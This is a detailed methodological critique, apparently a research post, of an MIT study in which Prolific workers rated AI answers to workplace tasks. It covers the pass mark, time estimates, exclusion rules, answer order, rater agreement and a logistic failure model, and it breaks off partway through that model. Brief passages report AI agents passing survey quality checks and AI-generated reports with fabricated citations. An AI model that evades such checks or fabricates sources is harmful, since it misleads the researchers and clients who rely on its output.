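The restaurant bill shows how checking an answer might help. A $12 plate of calamari, reduced to $6 at half price, is split between two of the bills, so each should show $3. The answer that the researchers print as a bad example charges $6 on both, which makes the first bill $63.08 instead of $59.84. A calculator wouldn't have helped, because the arithmetic is correct and only the calamari charge is wrong. Checking the two calamari charges against the price of one plate could have caught the mistake.

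*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence of how much such help adds. The study, done for OpenAI, tested models on work tasks that professionals had written, many with files to read and documents to produce. It included six of the MIT study's 41 models, and the OpenAI ones could search the web and run code. Both o3 and GPT-5 did better when they had more time to reason. Graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often when a prompt urged it to check that work, partly by looking at images of the finished pages.

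That figure doesn't apply directly to the MIT study. Much of the new prompt aimed to prevent faulty documents. It cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86% to 64% and eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of the PDFs. The models in the MIT study produced no such files. Still, Patwardhan and colleagues made these gains with one general prompt, so a company that put serious effort into a system for one kind of work could probably beat the MIT study's success rates.

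It is harder to say whether tools and tuning would also change the estimated pace of progress. Better prompts may help older models most, which would mean the measured improvement is too large. But newer models are likely to make better use of tools, which would mean it is too small. The researchers could estimate both effects by retesting a few old and new models on the same scenarios, with a better prompt and then with tools.

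### A week's work in 700 words

The 700-word limit on answers kept the survey manageable, since each worker had to read five of them. The limit hardly matters for a restaurant bill, but the scenario for the one-week leadership programme asks for about ten separate things, so a model had roughly 70 words for each.

The limit also conflicts with GPT-5's instructions, which allowed three pages for a good answer, or about 1,500 words at 500 words a page. Some scenarios may therefore call for answers twice as long as the models could give.

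Mertens and colleagues defend the limit partly by noting that 84% of answers were under 600 words. This is weaker evidence than it seems. They had also asked for concise answers, "shorter if possible", so a model may have stopped at 550 words to follow the instructions even if it had more to add. The figure also combines tasks of every length. In July, about a tenth of the ratings concerned tasks of 25 hours or more. Even if every answer to those tasks had exceeded 600 words, 84% of all answers could still have been under 600. Publishing answer lengths by task duration would show whether the limit mattered for the longest tasks, where one would most expect an effect.

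Their other argument, that a limit which lowered scores would make the curve steeper, doesn't hold if workers accept an outline as a complete response. An example in the July revision suggests that they may. The scenario asks for a training session on new office software that "provides a quick-reference guide and short post-training quiz". The researchers present one answer as good and say it meets each requirement with specific details, but it contains neither the guide nor the quiz. It proposes giving staff links to them, and someone would still have to write both.

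To test the effect of the limit directly, the models could answer the longest tasks again without it, and workers could rate both versions and say how much work remains. Workers would need more time to read each answer, but only for a small part of the sample.

### The age of the models

The newest models in the pool came out in August 2025, the month before workers began rating. Mertens and colleagues kept collecting ratings until July 2026 without adding newer models. A fixed pool lets them combine all the ratings, but the study goes out of date quickly. As of December 2026, the leading public models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, none of which is in the sample.

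The success rates therefore describe models from 2023 to 2025. The overall rate of 60% is lower than that of the best models from those years because it includes models such as Llama 2 7B, from 2023, and Gemma 3 1B, which is small enough to run on a phone. In the July revision, frontier models from the third quarter of 2025 have a success rate above 70% on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

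At the study's estimate of 8 to 10 percentage points a year, success rates would have risen by another 11 to 13 points in the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026, and by more if progress has sped up. The old answers also can't show whether the curve is still as flat for today's models. The researchers could find out fairly cheaply by running a few of the newest models on scenarios that workers have already approved, though they would have to pay workers to rate the new answers.

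## Recruiting workers and having them rate the answers

Mertens and colleagues needed raters from hundreds of occupations who could tell usable work from work that only looks usable. They recruited the raters through Prolific, where people take part in studies for pay, and began collecting ratings on 22 September 2025.

### Who could take part

Participants had to live in the US, have at least six months' work experience in the occupation and have a Prolific approval rating (the share of their past submissions that researchers accepted) of at least 75%. The experience requirement excluded 21% of the people who had tried to take the survey by April, and 13.7% by July.

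The July figure includes the earlier participants, so the rate among newcomers must have been even lower, roughly 11% if attempts grew in proportion to ratings. The researchers don't explain the drop. They may have become better at inviting people from the right occupations, or people without the required experience may have learned which answers would get them in.

The second possibility is hard to rule out, because the researchers couldn't check most people's work history. They relied mainly on what they call implicit validation, which seems to mean screening participants and their responses for warning signs such as contradictions. That catches careless people, but an attentive person who has never done the job could still pass. The researchers could verify experience directly for some participants in some occupations, and they found no meaningful difference between these people's responses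 and those of the others who passed. This is somewhat reassuring, but they don't name the occupations, give the number of people or say which responses they compared, so readers can't tell whether the result holds for nurses and electricians as well as for office workers.

How much inexperience matters depends on the task. Anyone with patience can check a restaurant bill, but someone who has never worked in a pharmacy would have to judge an answer about drug interactions largely by how confident it sounds, and would probably rate it too highly.

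Six months is also less experience than many jobs require. In April, the occupations in the sample required an average of 1.8 years of work experience, and those in the full set the researchers hoped to cover required an average of 2 years. Many raters probably had far more than six months, but a person could qualify to judge work in an occupation without having enough experience to be hired in it.

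The mix of occupations depended on who uses Prolific. The April sample leaned towards white-collar work and had too few occupations that require postgraduate education. It included 1,955 ratings for computing and mathematical jobs, but 250 for legal ones and 40 for farming, fishing and forestry. Each session produced five ratings, so legal work had 50 sessions and farming had eight. By July, legal work had 120 sessions and farming had 35. Mertens and colleagues suggested in April that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, which would make the overall success rate too high.

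### One session from start to finish

A waiter who joined the survey would first choose one task from a list of O*NET tasks for waiters. This lets people judge work they know, but it leaves unpopular tasks until last. By July, 42% of the tasks in the pool still had no rating. If workers avoid tasks that are rare or hard to judge, the success rate could shift as the remaining tasks are rated. Comparing the tasks that workers chose early with those they chose late, within the same occupation, would give an early indication of whether it will.

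The waiter then read a scenario and judged whether it was understandable, realistic and representative. If it wasn't, the waiter got another one. Once a scenario passed, the waiter saw the five answers. The study showed them in a fixed order at first and in random order from February 2026.

The researchers didn't tell workers that AI had written the answers, presumably so that opinions about AI wouldn't affect the scores. Many workers may have guessed. Course slides from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) list Prolific among the platforms whose workers label training data for AI, so some raters had probably already seen a lot of AI writing. Some answers also contained telltale text that few employees would write. One of the hotel rotas that Mertens and colleagues published in July begins with a promise to meet "the given task scenario", and one of the training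 plans has its O*NET task printed near the top. Asking workers at the end who they thought had written the answers would have shown how many had guessed and whether those workers gave different scores.

Workers also reported how long the task takes, how difficult it is and how often it comes up in their job. The researchers have published only the results on how long tasks take. O*NET lists each task once, however much time people spend on it. The frequency answers could be used to give common tasks more weight, which would bring the success rate closer to the share of actual work the models can do.

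After reading all five answers, workers said whether they had enough information and context to judge them. The researchers kept only the data from workers who said they did, plus data from a small pilot that didn't include the question (2.2% of the April ratings and 0.6% of the July ones). Dropping people who felt unable to judge is reasonable, but it could raise the success rate. Some of them may have felt that way because nobody could judge the answer without seeing, for example, a client's file or a broken machine, and models would probably struggle with those tasks too.

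Each completed session produced five ratings, so the 17,205 ratings in April came from 3,441 sessions and the 60,845 in July came from 12,169. The July sessions covered 12,078 task instances, so nearly every instance had a single judge. Averaging over thousands of sessions roughly cancels out the differences between strict and lenient judges, but not the mistakes that most judges make in the same direction.

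A session could also be hard work, since a worker might have to read a scenario of up to 150 words and five answers of up to 700 words each. Reading the maximum of 3,650 words would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting time spent checking figures.

### The scale from 1 to 9

Workers chose among nine scores, each with its own description:

| Score | Group | Description |
|---|---|---|
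| 1 | Unusable | Start again from scratch |
| 2 | Unusable | Almost everything has to change |
| 3 | Unusable | Most elements have to change |
| 4 | Usable with edits | Major edits |
| 5 | Usable with edits | Moderate edits |
| 6 | Usable with edits | Minor edits |
| 7 | Usable as is | Minimally sufficient |
| 8 | Usable as is | Average quality |
| 9 | Usable as is | Superior quality |

Workers scored each answer by how they thought a hypothetical manager would view it. This encouraged them to apply workplace standards instead of personal taste. It also made each rating a prediction about someone else, and managers differ in how closely they read and which flaws they accept.

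Mertens and colleagues use 7 as the main cut-off because they want to measure automation, and answers rated 7 or above need no human edits. When an answer is rated 4 to 6, a person still has to revise it, so the model has helped with the task without completing it.

The pass mark of 7 counts some useful answers as failures. If a model drafts a week-long training programme and gets one date wrong, a worker could fairly score it 6 for needing a minor edit. The draft would then count as a failure, the same as an unusable answer, even though the model had saved most of a week's work. Such near misses could be common. In July, 40% of answers scored below 7, but no more than 10% scored below 4, so at least 30% were usable with edits. The success rate therefore understates how much models could help a worker who is willing to correct their answers.

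The name "minimally sufficient" has also misled readers, because 7 is the lowest passing score and most passing answers scored higher. In April, Fortune ran an article with a headline saying that AI is still just minimally sufficient "most of the time." In the July results, 60% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27% scored 9. About one answer in ten scored exactly 7, and more than four in five passing answers matched or beat the quality workers expect from an average colleague. The April results were similar, with the fitted curves putting 60% of answers at 7 or above and 49% at 8 or above for a task that takes two and a half hours.

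An employer may care less about the quality of a typical answer than about how often answers are wrong. A restaurant that prints 200 bills a night and gets 95% right still hands out ten wrong ones. At a success rate of 60%, someone has to check every answer to find the 40% that need fixing, and for some tasks checking takes nearly as long as doing the task. Mertens told Murray that people shouldn't read the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today.

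A manager's approval doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Fortune describes two reports full of fabrications that the consulting firm Deloitte produced for government clients in Australia and Canada, and a law firm that apologised after fake AI-generated citations appeared in a bankruptcy filing. Someone at each firm presumably thought the work was good enough to send out, so a worker who predicted that a manager would accept it would have been right, even though it was unusable.

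Ratings like these also can't establish very high reliability. METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% reliability in its own tests would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with faulty tasks or wrong marks affecting far less than 1% of the results. The MIT study has enough tasks, but one person's opinion of each scenario is far less accurate than that. If workers wrongly reject 3% of flawless answers, a perfect model would score 97%. The study can show that models have gone from 60% to 70%, but an employer couldn't use it to tell whether a model is right 97% or 99.9% of the time.

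### What a rater has to catch

The restaurant bill from the earlier sections is a good test of a rater's attention because it has a correct answer. Food carries 8% tax and alcohol 10%. The first two of the five guests have a burger for $14, a pasta for $16, two cocktails at $11 each and half a plate of calamari. The last two have a $6 beer and the other half of the calamari.

At half price, the $12 calamari comes to $6, or $3 for each half. The food on the first bill comes to $33, or $35.64 with tax, and the cocktails come to $22, or $24.20 with tax. That makes $59.84. The bad answer charges $6 for each half:

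| Bill | Correct total | Total in the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guests 1 and 2 | $59.84 | $63.08 |
| Guest 3, after a $15 gift card | $8.76 | $8.76 |
| Guests 4 and 5 | $9.84 | $13.08 |
| Whole table | $78.44 | $84.92 |

The guests pay $12 for a plate that should cost $6, plus 48 cents in extra tax.

The bill lists "Half Calamari (Happy Hour 50% off): $6.00", which looks right because half of $12 is $6. Checking the sums won't reveal the mistake, so the rater has to notice that the price needs halving twice, once for the discount and once for the split.

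The worker in this case did note that the answer contained factual errors, according to the July revision. Workers who rated the bad versions of the hotel rota and the training plan noted that the answers were confusing and missed steps. The similar wording suggests that workers chose reasons from a list. Publishing how often they chose each reason would show whether answers usually fail because they are wrong or because they are hard to follow.

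Few of the other scenarios are this easy to check. The good version of the hotel rota schedules 514 hours of labour. A rater has to add up 35 figures to verify that total, and follow each employee across three days to verify the rest periods. The leadership programme scenario has no right answer. A rater can see whether the plan has a budget and a way to select participants, but not whether it would produce good supervisors.

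If raters miss more faults in longer tasks, this could flatten the curve of success rate against task length, on which the study's main conclusion depends. As an invented example, if models succeed on 70% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, and raters overlook a tenth of the failures on short tasks but half of those on long ones, the measured success rates would be 73% and 70%. A 30-point decline would appear as a 3-point one. The real difference in how many failures raters miss may be much smaller. The researchers could measure it by paying specialists to spend several hours checking a sample of answers to long tasks, then comparing their verdicts with the original scores.

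### Asking how long the task would take

Task duration is the worker's estimate of how long a person would need to do the task, not a time limit for the models. Fortune confused the two when it reported that top scores stayed below 50% "regardless of how much time an AI model had". In July, the median estimate was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the ratings were for tasks estimated to take half an hour or less.

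In the main survey, workers estimated how long the task takes after seeing the models' answers, which could have influenced their estimates. Someone who has just read five poor answers may decide that the task is harder than it looked and takes longer. Low scores would then correlate with long durations even if task length had no effect on the models' performance. A neat one-page answer could instead make a week-long task seem much shorter.

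In the pilot, workers gave their time estimates before seeing any answers. To find out whether it mattered when they gave them, Mertens and colleagues calculated the duration slope in three ways. The slope is the change in the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure) when a task takes ten times as long. A slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success.

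| Estimates used | Slope, April | Slope, July |
|---|---|---|
| Main measure, combining both kinds | -0.311 | -0.269 |
| Only those given after seeing the answers | -0.316 | -0.270 |
| Only those given before seeing the answers | -0.296 | -0.262 |

The researchers' choice of estimates makes very little difference. Starting from a 60% success rate, a tenfold increase in length lowers success by 7.3 to 7.8 percentage points in April and by 6.4 to 6.6 in July.

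Mertens and colleagues write that only the pilot workers estimated the time beforehand, but the calculation in the last row covers all 17,205 ratings in April and all 60,845 in July. The most likely explanation is that everyone gave an estimate at the start and nearly everyone gave another at the end. If so, the check is strong, because it compares two estimates from the same people. It still shows only that the timing of the question hardly matters, since workers could be equally wrong both times.

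Workers' rough time estimates are good enough for some purposes. An experienced worker can surely tell a five-minute task from a four-hour one, and the study mostly compares tasks that differ this much. Estimating two hours for a one-hour task changes the predicted success rate by only about two percentage points. Random errors make a curve look flatter than it is, but the researchers concluded from a simulation in July that the errors would have to be implausibly large to explain their result.

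It is less clear which activity the workers were timing. The tutoring scenario asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call, and its recorded duration is 30 minutes. That may be how long the outline would take to write, but it is also the length of the call. If workers sometimes gave the length of the real activity when the model only had to describe it, some durations refer to work that no model attempted.

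Units could also distort the time estimates. The study's charts mark eight hours and one day as separate points, so a day is presumably 24 hours. Neither version of the paper explains how workers entered their estimates. If a worker thinking of a 40-hour working week entered "one week" and the researchers recorded 168 hours, the task would appear about four times as long as it is. This would stretch only the long end of the scale, making the curve flatter there.

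An alternative is to time people as they do the work. METR did this for most of its tasks, but *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote one of the tasks, describes problems with that method too. Testers could give up when they weren't making progress, and METR in effect stopped most attempts that reached eight hours. It then averaged the times of only the successful attempts. The contributor therefore suspects the times are too short, especially for hard tasks, and trusts METR's estimates for untimed tasks even less. Nobody had finished the contributor's own task under timed conditions, so its estimate relied mainly on the hours one tester had reported.

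The MIT group could not have timed every task. At the July average of 10.6 hours, doing all 12,078 task instances once would take about 128,000 hours, or more than 60 years of full-time work for one person. Timing a few hundred of the shorter ones would be affordable and would show how far off workers' estimates are, at least for tasks of up to a few hours.

Even perfectly accurate timings would not show how much a task's steps depend on one another. A clerk who spends eight hours entering 200 unrelated invoices can get one wrong without affecting the others. An accountant who spends eight hours tracing a discrepancy through a company's books may reach the wrong conclusion because of one early mistake. Long chains of dependent steps, like the accountant's, would make a model's success fall steeply as tasks get longer.

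## Discarding bad data and checking the ratings for bias

Mertens and colleagues discarded about 34.6% of the workers' data in the April version and 43.0% in the July revision, and collected replacements as they went. The July share includes the earlier data, so if both shares count ratings, they must have discarded roughly 46% of what came in between the two versions. The 60,845 ratings in the July revision are what remained after cleaning.

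They excluded workers under five rules:

| Reason for exclusion | Problem it catches | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failing more than one of four attention checks | People who don't read the questions | A chatbot passes easily |
| Giving nearly the same score to every answer | People who click the same button throughout | Five answers can really be equally good |
| Estimating an implausible task duration | Typing errors and wild guesses | An estimate can be three times too long and still look plausible |
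| Spending very little time on a page, or showing no activity | People who click through | Someone consulting a chatbot may take longer than usual |
| Contradicting themselves | Random answers and some invented job histories | A careful liar is consistent |

Attention checks are questions with obvious answers that show whether someone is reading. Workers who failed more than one made up 9.8% in April and 11.6% in July, so most of the discarded data fell under the other four rules. The researchers give no thresholds for those rules and don't report how much each one removed. "Implausible" in particular leaves room for judgement. Some July ratings concern tasks that workers said take less than a minute, hardly longer than reading the scenario.

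### Cleaner data and a narrower sample

Removing careless workers should make the results more accurate, because random scores make good and bad models look alike. The rule about near-identical scores is riskier than the others because it depends on the ratings themselves. If five models all get a restaurant bill right, an honest worker will give five similar scores and may be excluded. More answers pass than fail, so the rule probably removes more sessions with five good answers than with five bad ones, which would lower the measured success rate. It would also flatten the curve of success against task length if most of those sessions concern short tasks. The size of both effects depends on how similar the scores must be for the rule to apply.

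Researchers can avoid the problem by selecting people before the main survey. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, compared responses from online participants, AI agents and people in a laboratory, and found high-quality responses on some platforms but not others. They recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the reliable participants to a second. The ratings people give in the second study then don't affect whether those ratings are kept. For the MIT group, though, some occupations have few workers on Prolific, and a preliminary round would leave even fewer.

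In July, Mertens and colleagues tested whether attentiveness affects their results by comparing workers who passed all four attention checks with those who failed one. Workers who failed one gave 24,680 of the 60,845 ratings, or 41%. That is roughly what one would expect if every worker had a 15% chance of failing each check. In that case, about 10% would fail two or more, close to the 11.6% the researchers report. Many of the single failures are therefore probably ordinary lapses or the result of a confusing question.

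| | Failed no check | Failed one check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 36,165 | 24,680 |
| Duration slope | -0.267 | -0.272 |
| Yearly gain in log-odds from newer models | 0.414 | 0.336 |

The duration slopes are nearly the same, which is good evidence that inattention doesn't explain the flat curve. Success rates are also within about half a percentage point of each other for a task of median length.

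The last row, which the researchers don't discuss, shows a clearer difference. Starting from a 60% success rate, newer models gain about 10 percentage points a year according to workers who failed no check, but only 8 according to those who failed one. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Less attentive workers seem to have more trouble telling better models from worse ones, so the study may slightly underestimate how fast models are improving.

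This comparison covers only workers who remained after the data cleaning, so it can't show what the excluded workers would have added or whether the rule about similar scores removed honest workers. The researchers already have the data to answer both questions by rerunning the main estimates with each rule relaxed in turn.

### The order of the answers

Until 4 February 2026, workers saw the five models' answers in a fixed order. Order can affect scores, since the first answer may set the standard for the rest and a tired worker may only skim the fifth. Random order spreads these effects evenly over the models, while a fixed order may benefit the same models every time. For example, if the largest models always came first, part of their apparent advantage could come from their position. Neither version of the paper includes the order used.

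Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the problem and report the duration slope separately for the two periods:

| | Ratings, April | Slope, April | Ratings, July | Slope, July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 12,930 | -0.340 | 12,640 | -0.361 |
| Random order | 4,275 | -0.223 | 48,205 | -0.243 |
| All ratings | 17,205 | -0.311 | 60,845 | -0.269 |
| All ratings, after correction | 17,205 | -0.305 | 60,845 | -0.263 |

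Three-quarters of the April ratings came from the fixed-order period, compared with a fifth of the July ones. In July, a tenfold increase in task length lowers success from 60% to about 51% in the fixed-order ratings and to 54% in the random-order ones. The researchers point out that the flatter curve in the random-order ratings, which are the better data, strengthens their conclusion.

It is less certain that the order caused the difference. A bias towards the first answer should affect short and long tasks about equally, which would leave the slope much the same. But the workers and tasks also changed between the two periods, because people chose from a list where more and more tasks were already done. The researchers could have separated the effect of order from these changes by randomising the order for half the workers from the start.

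The fixed-order row also suggests that cleaning decisions can affect the slope. All of those ratings date from before 4 February, so no new ones could be added. Yet the July data had 290 fewer of them than the April data, and the slope was 0.021 steeper. Dropping 2% of the ratings at random would typically change the slope by about 0.005, so either the dropped ratings were unusual or the researchers also revised other data, such as the durations. The change is small compared with the gap between this study and METR's, whose data give a slope of -1.08.

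To correct for the fixed order, Mertens and colleagues used two steps:

1. **Estimate the bias.** They calculated how much scores differed between the two periods and between the five positions on the page.
2. **Adjust the scores.** They changed each fixed-order score by the estimated amounts, left the random-order scores alone and counted again how many reached 7.

The second step is meant to remove the effect of position, but the formula printed in both versions adds that effect to the score when it should subtract it. If workers scored the fifth answer 0.2 points too low, the formula would lower the score by another 0.2. This may be only a misprint, but checking would require the researchers' code.

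Even with the right formula, a correction of this kind doesn't suit a pass mark. Workers gave whole-number scores, and about one answer in ten scored exactly 7, the lowest pass. Lowering the scores for one position by 0.05 would fail every 7 there, but raising them would turn 6s into passes only if the correction were at least a full point.

For a task of median length, the correction lowers the curve's success rate from 60.2% to about 57.5% in April and from 60.4% to 59.6% in July. The slope barely changes, which is what the researchers wanted to check, but the corrected success rates aren't reliable.

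Dropping the fixed-order ratings would be simpler and would leave 48,205, nearly three times the entire April sample. The researchers report the duration slope for these alone, but not the gap between large and small models or the gain from newer models. A fixed order could distort those two comparisons the most.

### Who is missing from the sample

The April sample also differed from the 900 or more occupations that the researchers eventually want to cover. It had too much white-collar work, too few occupations that need a postgraduate degree, and a lower median wage ($29 an hour, against $33 in the full set).

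Mertens and colleagues suspect their success rates are too high, because occupations with few willing participants may also be harder to automate. Surgeons and senior lawyers, for example, have little reason to rate texts on Prolific for a modest payment, and their work may well be harder for a model than a typical participant's. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any job family in both versions.

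The shortage of manual work should have the opposite effect, because models scored highest on the written parts of manual jobs. The two errors may therefore partly cancel out.

Between April and July, the mix of job families changed noticeably, with food service falling from 4.9% to 2.1% of ratings and science rising from 3.5% to 6.2%. A rough test suggests that the mix has very little effect on the overall success rate, which changes only from 59.7% to 59.5% when the April success rates are applied to the July mix.

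This calculation can't detect differences within job families. Healthcare practitioners include both surgeons and pharmacy technicians, and the calculation wouldn't reveal that a sample had too many technicians. The July revision doesn't repeat the comparison of wages and education, although 42% of the tasks in the pool still had no ratings. If models succeeded on only 50% of the unrated tasks, the overall success rate would fall from 60% to about 56%. A bias of that size would matter for forecasting when models will reach a given success rate, but it wouldn't change the general findings.

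### One judge per answer

Almost every answer in the study has a score from only one worker, and neither version reports any measure of agreement between workers. If a restaurant manager gives a staff rota a 7, for example, readers can't tell how close a second manager's score would be.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of worker affects the ratings. In the July data, older workers gave passing scores more often, even after the researchers adjusted for education, income and several other characteristics. The gap between a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old is about four percentage points. The two can't be applying the same standard to the same work, though neither is necessarily wrong.

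Other studies have found that two experts grading the same material often disagree. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 sets of instructions that help AI agents do medical research. They chose the same quality category for only 37% of the sets and were within one category for 75%. They hadn't agreed on reference examples beforehand. The MIT workers had a description for each score, but Mertens and colleagues don't mention any practice on shared examples.

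Raters can disagree by more than the effect being measured. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) tested whether extra instructions improved AI agents' analysis of lung-cancer data. The two experts who scored quality differed by 0.67 points on average, while the apparent benefit of the instructions was 0.39 points. The study was small, and random disagreement matters less in one with thousands of sessions.

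High agreement between raters can also be misleading. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged 908 comments that human and AI reviewers had made on research papers. They agreed 86% of the time on whether a comment was correct. But they considered most comments correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. When they rated the comments' significance on a three-level scale, agreement dropped to 60%.

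Judging whether AI can do a task is no easier than judging its answer. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), at least two AI specialists rated how far current AI could automate each job task. Their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though the researchers arranged extra reviews when ratings were far apart.

Most of this material is more specialised than the MIT scenarios. Two waiters would probably agree about a restaurant bill if both noticed the calamari, but they would have less basis for judging the leadership programme.

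Disagreement between workers matters because it makes differences look smaller. Suppose each worker gives the wrong verdict 15% of the time, equally often in both directions. Two workers would then agree on about 75% of answers, and measured differences would be 30% smaller than the real ones. A 10-point gap between old and new models would show up as 7 points, making progress look slower. A 10-point gap between short and long tasks would shrink just as much, making the curve look flatter.

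Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the whole difference from METR, though. With a slope like METR's, a tenfold increase in task length would lower success from 60% to 34%, but in the July data it fell only to about 53%. If random mistakes alone caused this gap, workers would have to be wrong roughly 37% of the time, and two workers would agree on only 53% of answers, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

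Each worker scored all five answers to a scenario, so a worker's strictness doesn't affect how the answers rank within a session. The researchers' margins of error also allow for similarities between one worker's scores, but neither feature shows whether the scores are right.

The exclusion rules can't detect honest disagreement, because a worker with unusual standards can still be attentive and consistent. The MIT study could address this by having more people judge the same answers, as Patwardhan and colleagues did for part of their OpenAI study. Giving 300 of the MIT scenarios to two more workers each would take 600 sessions, about 5% of the July total, and would show how much of the variation in scores comes from the judges.

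### Workers who ask a chatbot

A worker could also paste the scenario and the five answers into ChatGPT and ask for scores. This would probably raise the success rate, because language models tend to give higher scores to text written by language models.

The best evidence on how often online workers use AI to answer surveys comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly and compared the chat times with those of 712,930 survey submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used it this way at least once, 21 people were responsible for 64% of the cases.

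That is a low rate, but it may understate AI use in the MIT study. AI help was more common in longer surveys, and MIT sessions could be long. The researchers also didn't have histories from other chatbots, which about three-quarters of their participants used. But they had chosen regular ChatGPT users, so the rate among all Prolific workers could be lower.

A smaller experiment found more AI use. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, just before the MIT group began collecting ratings. To detect AI use, they recorded copying and pasting and asked people at the end whether they had used it. On Prolific, they flagged 8% of participants in a five-minute survey and 2% in a ten-minute one. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a rival platform, they flagged 84% in the five-minute survey. Each group had only about 50 people, so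 8% means four participants, but the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. By recruiting on Prolific, the MIT group probably avoided the worst of this problem.

The study's checks would catch only some of these workers:

- **Approval ratings** offer almost no protection. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as of the others.
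- **Time limits** would miss most cases. The participants whom Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI took a median of about ten minutes, compared with six for the rest.
- **Attention checks** could catch people who use AI for some questions and click carelessly through others. In the drone survey, 67% of suspected AI users passed a comprehension question, against 91% of other participants.
- **Prolific's text detector** screens only open-ended answers, so it wouldn't notice a chatbot choosing a score from 1 to 9. About half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other restricted answers.

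Xu and Malkin also found a simple way to prevent AI use. They asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and detected no use. Mertens and colleagues don't report making such a request.

An AI agent that completes the whole survey would be harder to stop. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, such agents can pass nearly all conventional quality checks. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that agents make up at most 1% of respondents on most platforms. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of participants across seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

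Prolific now has a tool to detect these agents. In a trial described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, it identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. The trial's lead author works for Prolific. The company launched the tool in February 2026, according to an open letter from its chief executive, Phelim Bradley, so it wasn't available for the first four months of the MIT survey. Mertens and colleagues don't say whether they used it afterwards.

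Ratings from chatbots could have distorted the average success rate only to a limited extent. If chatbots had supplied 1% of the ratings and passed every answer, the success rate among human judges would be 59.6% instead of 60%. If they had supplied 8%, it would be about 56.5%. The effect could be much larger in a small job family such as farming, where the July results come from 35 sessions and one worker who repeatedly used a chatbot could noticeably change the success rate.

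## Turning ratings into success rates and forecasts

To show how the chance of a passing score changes with task duration, Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, which is a straight line when success is measured in log-odds and can never predict a rate below 0% or above 100%. In April it came out as:

log-odds of success = 1.09 - 0.31 × log10(task duration in minutes)

The log10 term counts factors of ten, so it is 1 for ten minutes, 2 for 100 and 3 for 1,000. For a ten-minute task the log-odds are 1.09 - 0.31 = 0.78. Raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.78 gives 2.18 passes for every failure, a success rate of 69%. The July curve, 1.02 - 0.27 × log10(minutes), gives almost the same results:

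| Task duration | Success rate, April | Success rate, July |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 69% | 68% |
| 100 minutes | 62% | 62% |
| 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) | 54% | 55% |
| 10,000 minutes (about 7 days) | 46% | 49% |

Neither version of the paper specifies the equation's unit of time, but it appears to be minutes. For the April median of 2.5 hours, the equation gives the observed 60% if the unit is minutes, 72% if it is hours and 47% if it is seconds.

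### How precise the curve is

The slope of -0.31 has a standard error of 0.029, so the true value probably lies between -0.37 and -0.25. In July the range narrows to between -0.30 and -0.24. Both ranges come from clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation among each worker's five ratings. A rough calculation from the spread of task durations suggests that the 17,205 April ratings estimate this slope about as precisely as 9,500 independent ratings would.

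The curve predicts average success rates well but individual results very poorly. Its pseudo R-squared, which measures how much better it predicts individual results than guessing 60% for every answer, is 0.0085 in April and 0.0055 in July, on a scale where 0 means no better and 1 means perfect. The slope can still be estimated precisely despite these low values. According to the April curve, an answer is more likely to pass than fail on any task shorter than about 54 hours. The great majority of tasks are shorter than that, so knowing a task's duration hardly ever changes whether a pass or a fail is the better prediction.

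In an appendix to the April preprint, the researchers sorted the ratings into ten groups by duration and fitted a straight line to the group averages, which gave an R-squared of 0.98. With up to 100 narrower groups, the R-squared dropped to 0.18. Averaging removes most of the differences between individual answers, so the 0.98 shows only that the ten averages lie close to a straight line.

Something other than duration must therefore separate most passes from most failures. Thompson and Saccocio (2026) point out in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI* that a success rate of two-thirds can arise in two ways. AI may do some tasks well every time and others badly, or it may succeed at the same task only some of the time. In the first case, a firm could hand over the reliable tasks, but in the second it would have to check everything. The study can't distinguish the two cases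 because workers saw at most one answer from each model to a given scenario.

### The "first fatal error" model

To explain why success should follow a logistic curve at all, Mertens and colleagues offer a simple model of failure. A task contains a chain of critical steps, and one fatal mistake anywhere in the chain makes the answer unacceptable. The argument has three parts:

1. **Steps needed.** The number of critical steps grows with task duration raised to some power, called gamma. If gamma is 1, a task that takes ten times as long has ten times as many steps. If gamma is 0.1, it has only 26% more.
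2. **Steps survived.** On each attempt, a model gets through some number of steps before its first fatal mistake. Better models last longer on average, but the number varies from attempt to attempt. Sigma measures how widely it varies.
3. **Success.** The answer passes if the model survives at least as many steps as the task needs.

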